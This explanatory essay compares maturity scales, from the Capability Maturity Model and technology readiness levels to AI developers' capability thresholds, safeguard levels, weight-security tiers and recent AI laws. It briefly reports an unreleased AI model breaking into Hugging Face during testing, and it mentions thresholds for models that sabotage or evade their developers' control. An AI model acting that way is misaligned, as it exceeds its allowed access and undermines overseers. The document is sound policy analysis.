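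Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues published the resulting list of ten problems in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (summer 2007). The most important was that suppliers were working at lower levels than they had achieved in formal appraisals. Two others help explain this. Organisations did not necessarily use their appraised processes on new projects, and after winning a contract they did not apply those processes consistently. Even if a supplier's level was accurate on the day of the appraisal, the department might therefore learn little from it about the team that would write its software.

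Rick Harris, who managed software development at General Motors' OnStar division, had a similar experience as a private customer. He told Koch that a manager at one of his level 5 suppliers did not know how to plan a software test, so Harris's staff had to train him. The supplier also fell far behind schedule on a project without telling Harris, although an organisation should have learned to manage schedules by level 2.

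The other seven problems arose partly because samples did not cover enough of the organisation that received the rating, some appraisers lacked skill or training, and ratings never expired. The model also did not define high maturity, and people disagreed about what it involved. Suppliers' statements about what the appraisers had examined were too vague to be useful, and government buyers had too little training to interpret the ratings.

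Schaeffer and colleagues do not report how many suppliers fell short or by how far, so their article shows that the problem existed but not how large it was. The department and its industry partners found it serious enough to change the appraisal rules, for instance by making ratings expire after three years.

The buyers had contributed to it. Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official turned contractor executive, said in 2002 that virtually every large defence contractor could point to at least one unit at level 4 or above. But less mature units still wrote most of the department's software, he said, mainly because programme managers did not ask for a level 3 rating from the unit that would do the work. The 1999 policy had required that rating, but only for the largest programmes. On smaller ones, a contractor could advertise its best unit and assign the work to another without breaking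 any rule.

### Whether the model or its buyers were at fault

James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, thought that the model itself encouraged this behaviour. Bach (1994) argues in *The Immaturity of CMM* that the model gives credit for established procedures whether or not they lead to good software. When management imposes a formal process, he writes, people often end up with two, a simplified one for show and a richer one that they use in secret. He also describes "level envy", in which a company tries to reach the next level instead of improving its work. Bach considered this a consequence of having levels at all, so he doubted that SEI could get rid of it.

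His main evidence was that companies such as Microsoft and Borland were successful and innovative, although they would probably be at level 1 by the model's standards. IBM scored well but had mishandled a large air traffic control project. Curtis replied that most of the companies that had ever sold software for personal computers had gone out of business, and that the survivors were notorious for late deliveries and defects. He added that IBM officials had admitted they got into trouble on the air traffic project by skipping many of their standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule.

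That is a reasonable defence of the process, but it should worry anyone who relies on the level. IBM's customer got little benefit from good procedures that the project did not follow, and the Defense Department reported the same problem with other suppliers 13 years later. SEI did not claim that a level guaranteed good results. One of its directors told Koch that a level 5 organisation could produce "software that might be garbage", though he thought a higher level greatly reduced the risk.

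Defenders of the model also reply that its purpose was to help companies improve and that buyers misused it. Curtis writes that the CMM was not originally devised to evaluate bidders, since Humphrey had begun developing its ideas at IBM by comparing successful projects with failures. *Comments on 'a critical look'* (Humphrey and Curtis, 1991) points out that SEI told evaluators to compare the strengths and weaknesses of each bidder's process rather than base their recommendations on maturity levels. The department made a similar point in 2007, when Schaeffer and colleagues noted that many of its programmes were asking bidders for maturity levels although no policy told them to.

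The history only partly supports this reply. Humphrey and colleagues wrote the 1987 method at the Air Force's request, put contractors in its title, and presented internal use as an alternative. The method also gave exact instructions for calculating a single level. ISACA still says the model was created to assess government contractors, and Curtis himself later told an interviewer, in TechTarget's *CMMI*, that the Defense Department's request for a way to evaluate them "was the beginning of CMM". Both accounts are probably true, since Humphrey brought the ideas from IBM and the Air Force, which had a purchasing problem, paid to turn them into a scale.

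The defenders have a stronger argument about incentives. A company that assesses itself to find its own weaknesses gains nothing from a false level 3, much like a language learner who is only planning what to study next. But in the early 1990s, Curtis repeatedly heard executives make the level itself the goal, announcing "Level 5 by 1995!" As that date approached, they lowered the goal to level 2 or 3. By the time of a follow-up assessment, he writes, everyone involved had an interest in reaching the next level and none in finding real problems, so "the answers are canned". Contracts created some of this pressure, but executives could also want a higher level for prestige, which fits Bach's view that the levels themselves are part of the problem.

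Buyers still ask for levels. ISACA's handbook gives them sample wording, such as a requirement that a supplier reach level 3 by the time it receives the contract. It also advises them to check that the appraisal covered the division that will do the work, a check the Pentagon's memo required in 1999.

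## The case that one number cannot carry the information

Honest ratings can also mislead. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies that had been evaluated separately used different units, one metric and the other English. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) gives this as an example of what technology readiness levels (TRLs) leave out. A correct level for each technology would not have revealed the mismatch, because the fault was in the connection between them. On this view, a maturity scale is a problem because it reduces everything the assessors learned to one number, and the decision may depend on something they had to leave out.

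### What users say is missing

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations, including NASA, the defence contractor Raytheon, BP, John Deere and a hardware group at Google, and sorted their complaints into 15 problems. Tomaschek and colleagues then surveyed a wider group to find out which problems mattered most. Only 113 of the 167 respondents answered every question needed for the ranking. They each saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every problem appeared five times, so its average score could range from −5, if everyone always picked it as the least critical, to 5, if everyone always picked it as the most critical.

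| Problem | What users lack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Guidance on making separate parts work together | 1.83 |
| Interface maturity | A rating for the connections between parts | 1.47 |
| Changed parts or surroundings | A settled way to rate a proven system after a modification or a move | 1.30 |
| Overall maturity | A measure for the whole system | 0.88 |
| Likelihood of progress | The chance of reaching the next level | 0.35 |
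| Imprecision | Clear boundaries between levels | 0.35 |
| Effort to progress | The time and money needed for the next level | 0.26 |
| Scope | A rule for whether to rate every part or only the critical ones | 0.24 |
| Subjectivity | Protection against raters' biases | 0.15 |
| Development process | The right minimum level for each decision gate | −0.23 |
| Waivers | Rules for letting an immature technology through a gate | −0.81 |
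| Acting on results | Guidance on which low ratings to deal with first | −0.82 |
| Back-up plans | A standard way to plan for alternatives | −0.84 |
| Roadmaps | A way to use levels in planning future products | −1.47 |
| Visual display | A good way to present hundreds of ratings | −2.67 |

The top four problems all concern whole systems, but engineers usually assign a TRL to one technology at a time. An engineer at the power company Alstom told Olechowski and colleagues that he did not consider a technology ready unless it worked with the parts around it, but that his company had not found a way to write this into its procedures. A technology manager at BP blamed many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years on "poor interface management".

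The sample probably exaggerates this pattern. Three-quarters of the respondents belonged to the International Council on Systems Engineering, and people whose job is to integrate components are likely to notice integration problems. Respondents picked subjectivity as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times, so its middling score reflects disagreement rather than indifference to bias.

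Some other problems arise because a level describes only a technology's present state. A product designer at Google wanted to know what his team had to do to get a technology to its next stage. He could not learn this from its current level, because one technology at level 5 may need a month of routine tests and another may need a material that nobody has invented.

Users also want contradictory things. They complain that levels leave out how a system fits together, yet they list the lack of a single measure for the whole system among their four biggest problems. Tomaschek and colleagues concluded there was a great need for such a measure. A year earlier, three of the four researchers had doubted that "one simple number" could usefully describe a complex system.

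### Why averages fail

The obvious way to rate a whole system is to average the levels of its parts. Suppose two systems have two parts each. System A has a radio at level 9, proven in flight, and a sensor at level 3, which has worked only in a laboratory experiment. System B has parts at levels 6 and 5. System A averages 6 and system B 5.5, so A looks slightly more mature despite its level 3 sensor.

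But TRLs are ordinal, so the manager could just as well relabel levels 3, 5, 6 and 9 as 1, 7, 8 and 9. System A then averages 5 and system B averages 7.5, which puts B well ahead even though nobody has built or tested anything new. Someone who thinks the hardest step is getting a technology out of the laboratory might prefer the new labels, and the definitions of the levels don't rule them out.

One response is to estimate how far apart the levels are. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, tried this with the analytic hierarchy process, a method that turns people's pairwise comparisons into numerical weights. But the distances probably differ between technologies. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, points out that the effort needed to take a sensor from level 5 to level 7 is unrelated to the effort needed to do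 the same for a power system.

Even if the distances between a scale's levels were meaningful, averages could still mislead. Kujawski borrows an example from *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis's book about the 2008 financial crisis. A group of borrowers who all have credit scores of 615 has the same average as a group in which half score 550 and half score 680. The mixed group is far more likely to produce huge losses, because the borrowers at 550 may default together, whatever the others score. Similarly, a proven radio does not make an unproven sensor more likely to work.

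### A formula for whole systems

Sauser and colleagues tried to improve on a plain average by rating the connections as well as the parts. Their integration readiness level (IRL) has nine steps, like the TRL scale. At level 1, engineers have chosen a medium to connect two technologies. At level 3, the two can exchange data that each can interpret. Sauser and colleagues warn that many failed projects stopped there because people assumed this was enough. Level 6 includes labelling units of measurement, which might have exposed the mismatch on the Mars orbiter. At level 9, the connection has worked on a real mission.

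The system readiness level (SRL) combines the two sets of ratings. Every technology *i* first gets its own score:

SRL<sub>i</sub> = (1/n<sub>i</sub>) × Σ<sub>j</sub> (IRL<sub>ij</sub>/9) × (TRL<sub>j</sub>/9)

The sum covers the technology itself and every technology connected to it, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of terms. A technology's connection to itself counts as 9. Dividing by 9 puts all the levels on a scale that ends at 1. The SRL of the whole system is the average of the technologies' scores.

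*System Readiness Level Update* (2009), a set of slides explaining the method, gives an example with three technologies. Technology 1 is at TRL 9, and technologies 2 and 3 are at TRL 6. The connection between 1 and 2 is only at IRL 1, the one between 2 and 3 is at IRL 7, and 1 and 3 do not connect. Technology 1 therefore scores (1 + 1/9 × 6/9) / 2, or about 0.54. Technologies 2 and 3 score 0.43 and 0.59, and the system scores 0.52. Sauser and colleagues match ranges of the SRL to the phases of a defence programme, and 0.52 falls in the phase when engineers are still developing the technologies.

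Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, used the same figures to criticize the formula. A manager who sees only 0.52 cannot tell that two of the parts have barely begun to connect. Kujawski then added a fully mature connection between technologies 1 and 3. The score of technology 3 rose from 0.59 to 0.73, above the 0.67 its own TRL would earn, though nobody had improved it. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, calls such calculations "meaningless" because both sets of levels are ordinal.

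A weak connection is even harder to spot in a larger system. Suppose engineers plan to connect two proven systems, each a chain of five technologies, by linking the end of one to the start of the other. Everything is at level 9 except the new connection, which is at level 1. By the formula, the combined system scores 0.94, high enough for the phase in which the armed forces are already using a system, although its two halves cannot yet exchange a signal.

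Sauser and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that nobody should judge a system by a single number, and that managers should also look at the spread of scores across its technologies. In their main example, based on a system for US Navy ships with 20 technologies, the overall SRL is 0.76. Technology 11 scores only 0.58 despite being at TRL 9, because both its connections are at IRL 5. Here the spread shows a problem that a list of TRLs would not show. But each technology's score is also an average, so it can hide a bad connection. In the example of the two chains, the technologies on either side of the new connection still score 0.70.

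They also compared the SRL to a student's grade point average, which likewise turns ordered grades into numbers. They accepted that the SRL cannot fairly compare different systems, just as a 3.2 in physics cannot fairly be compared with a 3.8 in biology. This limitation matters for a table that matches SRL ranges to programme phases, because it applies the same cut-offs to different systems, though Sauser and colleagues did advise organisations to adjust the table to their own circumstances. Kujawski rejects the comparison with grades because a good mark in one subject can make up for a bad one in another, but a programme should not go ahead with a critical technology that isn't ready.

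When Kujawski sent Sauser his criticisms before presenting them in 2010, Sauser replied that he could offer counterarguments and that the SRL had been "working well" for all his customers. He offered to put Kujawski in touch with them, but Kujawski says he never received their details. Ten years later, GAO reported in its guide that several programmes had successfully used a method developed from the SRL, though it had a shorter record than TRLs. Some of the experts who advised GAO had also founded a group to share the method, so GAO's verdict was not entirely independent. Systems engineers at John Deere tried to calculate an SRL for one of their projects but gave up, telling Olechowski and colleagues, "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

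A manager might still find a flawed index useful if calculating it forces engineers to list and rate every connection. Sauser and colleagues report that they could identify the weak connections in the Mars orbiter and three other troubled space projects by applying their integration levels afterwards. This is some support for rating connections, but not for multiplying the ratings together and averaging the results. Even the support for rating is limited, because a weak connection is easier to find when one knows where the failure occurred.

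### What the alternatives cost

The simplest alternative is to report the level of the weakest part. Under NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, a system takes the lowest TRL of anything in it. If nobody has put the parts together, the system gets a lower level than that, and experienced engineers judge how much lower. This rule keeps the convenience of one number and needs only the order of the levels, so system B ranks above system A under both the original labels (5 to 3) and the new ones (7 to 1).

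A director at Raytheon liked the rule because it quickly drew a manager's attention to the parts that needed money. But it can cause unnecessary alarm. An engineering manager at BP described valves for a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Nobody had tested the valves under the sea, so they were at level 3, and the rule put the whole device at level 3 too. "Management gets a minor stroke," he said, although a test in a pressure chamber could quickly have raised the valves to level 5. The rule also gives a system with one part at level 3 the same rating as one with fifty. NASA deals with this by separately assessing how difficult each part will be to advance, so its managers need more than the single rating.

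In *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) looked for a more sophisticated version of the same idea and found that tropical algebra has four properties they wanted in a system measure. Tropical algebra usually replaces addition with taking the smaller (or larger) of two numbers, and multiplication with ordinary addition. Taking the smaller of two levels is safe, but adding levels brings back the assumption that the steps between them are equal. Tropical algebra is also much harder to explain to a manager than "report the weakest part".

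A profile keeps more of the information by showing how many parts are at each level. For the system that scored 0.52, Kujawski's version has one row for the technologies, with two at level 6 and one at level 9, and another for the connections, with one at level 1 and one at level 7. Readers can see the problem, the connection at level 1, without doing any arithmetic. BP's managers received a bar chart that did this for more than 500 parts and also marked each as low, medium or high in development difficulty. The chart would have let them see that a part like the untested valve was immature but easy to fix.

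A profile leaves more of the judgment to the reader than a single number does. A profile of systems A and B does not show which is readier, because A has both the best part and the worst. That may be accurate, but a manager at a decision gate still has to say yes or no. The manager could set a minimum for each row, which amounts to reporting the weakest part again. Lawmakers would find a profile harder to write into a rule than a single level, and for AI models they would also have to allow for uncertainty in the test results. Long lists can also go unread. An engineer at Bombardier, the aircraft maker, said his colleagues generated lists of TRLs and then used them "listlessly".

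The remaining option is to keep the level but attach the evidence for it. NASA's appendix suggests a table with a row for each system, subsystem or component and columns for what engineers have built, at what scale, and where they have tested it. The table helps most when a proven technology moves to a new setting. NASA advises dropping the technology from level 9 to level 5 at first, and perhaps raising it to 6 or 7 if the new setting turns out to be close enough to the old one. A reader can't make that adjustment from the number 9 alone, but the table at least shows where the earlier tests took place.

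Evidence takes longer to collect and read than a number, and the reader needs enough expertise to judge it. GAO notes that even assessors may lack data on the other systems a technology has to interact with. Customers may not look at the evidence at all, as one supplier found with its Capability Maturity Model rating. Kujawski adds that neither a profile nor a weakest-part rule estimates what the next stage will cost or how long it will take. He recommends a full quantitative risk analysis for that, which is the most informative option but also the hardest for two parties to use without a specialist.

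## The case for tying AI safety duties to levels

Engineers who distrust a single readiness level can ask for the test results, and they agree that an immature part could ruin a mission. AI developers, governments and critics, however, disagree about whether the danger exists. In 2023, some researchers expected AI models to help people make biological weapons within a few years, while others thought this far-fetched. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that the two camps agree in advance on what a developer should do if such a model appeared.

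### Agreeing before the danger arrives

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state which AI abilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and to stop short of more dangerous ones until those protections improved. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, generalized it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, the developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a given ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready.

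Legislators who disagree about the odds of a dangerous AI model can agree more easily on a conditional rule than on an immediate one, because neither has to change the other's mind. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year, and one legislator puts the chance of a dangerous model next year at 60 per cent while another puts it at 2 per cent. The second legislator would expect an immediate requirement to waste nearly all the money. If the safeguard is required only once a dangerous model exists, she expects the rule to cost $200,000 on average, and her colleague still gets protection in the case he fears.

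This bargain works only if both legislators can tell when the condition has been met, and if the safeguard is ready by then. If engineers need two years to build the safeguard, a promise to start once the model exists would mean either using the model unprotected for those two years or holding it back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tries to address this by having the company start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has.

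A threshold also gives safety advocates an answer to Schelling's question, "If not here, where?" Each new model is only somewhat better than the last, so a developer can always argue that the current release is a poor place to start being strict. That argument is harder to make once the developer has publicly stated the level at which stricter measures begin.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that the moment a model reached a threshold would be a good time for companies and governments to act together.

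The policy seems to have worked best inside the company. Anthropic credits it with better classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The claim is plausible because blocking dangerous requests takes work from many teams, including those that run the product and those that hear from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and a published requirement gives these busy teams a reason to cooperate. Still, outsiders can't know what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

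OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have published frameworks since Anthropic did. But the hope for joint action largely failed. According to Anthropic, governments moved slowly, and the company was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act.

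### One biological threshold, from test to safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a commitment works in practice. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version then in force, had a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons.

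The company first checked whether a model differed enough from earlier ones to need full testing. A model needed full testing if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with gains in efficiency. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order full tests at any time.

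According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the full tests of biological weapons risk examined how far the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, whether experts could draw out dangerous help, how well the model handled long virology tasks, and whether it could get round the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. None of these tests could show directly that a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so the company had to infer that from performance on parts of the job.

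The policy then required the people who wanted to release the model to show that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help that CBRN-3 describes, so it applied the stronger safeguards. GAO's procedure for technology readiness levels (TRLs) has a similar effect, since assessors who lack evidence can refuse to give a rating. Both schemes make it harder to proceed when evidence is missing, because assessors can withhold a high TRL and the company assumes a high level of dangerous ability.

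Crossing CBRN-3 triggered two sets of safeguards at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The deployment standard required protection against persistent attempts to misuse the model. The security standard required strong protection against criminals and other non-state attackers who might steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. In practice, Anthropic installed classifiers, exempted some trusted users from them, paid outsiders to find ways around them, and tightened its security.

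Anthropic also had to check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4, which the policy reserved for more dangerous abilities. It therefore ran another round of expert testing aimed at that level, described in the model's system card. With the new safeguards in place and ASL-4 apparently unnecessary, the company could release the model.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates known weapons from novel ones. The threshold for known weapons still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic means weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

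A company can also give customers different versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which is less guarded. This is a practical reason to grade safeguards separately from models, as Anthropic has done since October 2024. A single level covering both the model and its safeguards could not distinguish Fable from Mythos.

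The safeguards inconvenience legitimate users too, and developers have to keep adjusting them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but a customer or regulator who knew only the safeguards' level could not have predicted how many requests they would block.

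### What four developers grade

Anthropic's scale is one of several. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, which describe model abilities that could cause severe harm without safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies more on test scores. The table identifies the version of each scheme by date.

| Developer | What it grades | Who decides | What follows |
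|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Whether models can help with known weapons, help with novel weapons, commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, or automate research; ASLs grade current safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own plan for each threshold, alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee | At High, tighter security and usually safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
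| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a written argument that the model is safe enough to release |
| xAI (August 2025) | Test results with safeguards on, such as the share of restricted biology questions the model answers | xAI | Release if the results meet the company's limit, such as fewer than 1 answer in 20 |

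"Level" and "threshold" mean different things in these schemes. A High rating from OpenAI means a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 concerns how well the safeguards work, so a very capable model can meet it by refusing harmful requests. A regulator therefore could not tell from the two results which company had the more dangerous model.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams, and its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep the baseline from shifting, as it does when developers compare each new model with their competitors' latest.

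OpenAI does consider its rivals when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires, though the threshold itself would stay the same. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

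OpenAI's scale had four levels until 2025, when the company dropped "low" and "medium" because it had not used them to make decisions. TRLs keep their early levels because researchers and funders use them to plan work that is years from a product. An if-then commitment needs a level only where someone must act, so a short scale may suit it better.

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest level, Critical, for the first time. Its framework calls for the company to stop further developing a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

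Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

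To meet the commitment, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation required. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

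But OpenAI's 2025 framework described the dangerous ability in some detail and left the matching safeguards for later. The company then announced in a single document that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. An if-then commitment is supposed to give outsiders a standard set in advance, but they had none against which to check the claim about safeguards.

### A security scale from outside the labs

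Developers have come closest to a common scale in security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing the weights. Theft matters because a thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it not to refuse.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What such attackers might have |
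|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days and $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

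Each RAND level depends on what a defence can withstand, much as a TRL depends on where a technology has worked. Companies are therefore free to choose their methods, and the level keeps its meaning as those methods change. But such a level is harder to check than a list of locks and passwords, because a company that has never faced a team of 100 professional hackers must estimate how it would fare against one.

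The steps between levels are very unequal. SL4 is meant to stop attackers with about ten times the budget of those at SL3, and for SL5 the budget is 100 times that of SL4. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A politician who sees a company move from SL3 to SL4 in a year might wrongly expect it to reach SL5 in another.

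Google DeepMind recommends about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for AI research, up to SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic also names SL4 for automated research, and for novel weapons, but since its 2026 rewrite it has presented SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. The two companies can compare these positions directly because both use a scale that neither wrote. Comparing an ASL with a Critical Capability Level requires reading both companies' documents.

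Companies are rewarded for reaching a RAND level, but not for reaching the thresholds that trigger it. The history of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) suggests that companies will want to claim the higher level as soon as customers or governments ask for it.

### Whether companies should set their own thresholds

Critics doubted from the start that companies should write these schemes. A threshold determines how much risk other people must live with, and a company that earns money from a model has reason to set it high. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers don't choose the safety limits they work under. Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, complained that Anthropic's first policy stated its thresholds too vaguely and did not quantify the risk the company would accept.

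Supporters mostly defended company thresholds as a first step, and METR did not offer its proposal as a substitute for regulation. In 2023 few governments had the staff or the access to models needed to write detailed thresholds, and companies could try out tests and safeguards that lawmakers might later require. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it hoped the policy would be "exportable" and perhaps offer insights for regulation.

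Anthropic has since gone further, arguing in its 2026 policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models, and whether that case is good enough. The company and its critics now largely agree on who should judge in the long run, but they differ more over whether the company's own judgement is acceptable until then. Williams and Freund, who on balance favour the 2026 rewrite, still write that for now the company will be "grading its own homework".

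The reply is convincing only if somebody eventually takes over from the companies. Company thresholds could also make that less likely, because a legislator who sees that every major developer has a framework may conclude that the problem is already being handled. The laws passed since 2025 give some indication of whether legislators are taking over.

### What the laws take from the frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses numerical cutoffs to decide whom it covers and lets companies define the risk levels. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows these thresholds to have several tiers but does not set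 any.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. A company therefore can't define catastrophe so narrowly that nothing would count, but it can still decide how capable a model must be before the danger is serious enough to act on.

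SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes the developer's voluntary commitments enforceable for as long as they remain in the framework. The developer can change its framework without permission, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

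Developers therefore have some reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will delay any model that reaches a certain score on a biology test, and another writes that it will consider all relevant evidence. If both release models that reach that score, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. Punishing broken promises is reasonable, but the rule does nothing to make companies offer precise ones.

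New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach as amended. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks and leaves them to define the thresholds. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own framework. The amended law relies on disclosure and on companies' compliance with their own rules.

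The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lets them show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter requires companies that sign it to define risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable and refer to a model's abilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

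That last condition means that a company must decide what comes next before a model reaches the top of its scale. In March 2025, Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment to define tests for each new ASL by the time it developed models at the level below. It had concluded that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The code requires only a measurable point that the company has yet to reach, whether or not thresholds fall into neat groups.

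Signatories still define their own tiers. Under the code, they should explain why their choices are appropriate and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees the definitions and can question them. This is more supervision than California provides, but it doesn't create a common scale. Britain could raise its language requirement for skilled workers by changing B1 to B2 because everyone used the same levels. Legislators can't change AI safety requirements this way while each developer defines its own thresholds.

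Companies may also put their legally enforceable commitments in a separate document from their better-known safety policy. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and not designed to meet every legal requirement, and it addresses the rules of SB 53 and similar laws in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. There are good reasons to do this, since laws define risks in their own ways and the company may want to promise more than they require. But readers cannot assume that a court would hold Anthropic to a threshold in the better-known policy.

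## Do higher levels go with better results?

Two parties can agree on exactly what a level means and still gain little from it if higher levels don't go with better results. For example, if weapons programmes that wait for mature technology overrun as badly as the others, waiting only delays them. Researchers have looked for a link between levels and results for both technology readiness levels (TRLs) and the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Most of their samples are small, and the programme offices and companies supplied most of the levels themselves.

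### Weapons programmes that began with mature technology

The best-known figures come from GAO, which reviews major weapons programmes every year. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 of them, worth over $950 billion. GAO asked each programme office which technologies its system depended on and what TRL each had reached when development began. It called a programme mature only if all of these technologies had reached level 7, or level 6 for satellites. It then compared the latest cost and time estimates with the first full estimates.

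| Average change since the first full estimate | All critical technologies mature | At least one immature |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 2.6% higher | 32.3% higher |
| Cost of each unit | Less than 1% higher | 30% higher |
| Schedule | Less than 1 month late | More than 20 months late |

The gap is large, but it depends on far fewer than 62 programmes. GAO had data on maturity at the start of development for only 37, of which 16 per cent, or about six, were mature. With so few, one lucky programme can shift the average substantially. GAO had found a similar gap in development costs a year earlier (4.8 per cent against 34.9), but many of the programmes were presumably the same.

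GAO also tested the Defense Department's lower standard of level 6. About 12 of the 37 programmes met it, and their development costs rose by 8.4 per cent on average. If those 12 include the six at level 7, and if GAO took simple averages, the other six overran by about 14 per cent on average. Overruns would then grow with each step down in maturity, which is encouraging for using the levels.

Part of the gap may come from where GAO started counting. Programmes generally make their first full estimate when development begins. A programme that waits for level 7 has already paid to get there, including for any surprises, while one that starts at level 5 does the same work after the estimate, so its unexpected costs count as overruns. The figures therefore show that mature programmes kept closer to their plans, which is useful to a legislature setting a budget, but not that they cost less in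 total.

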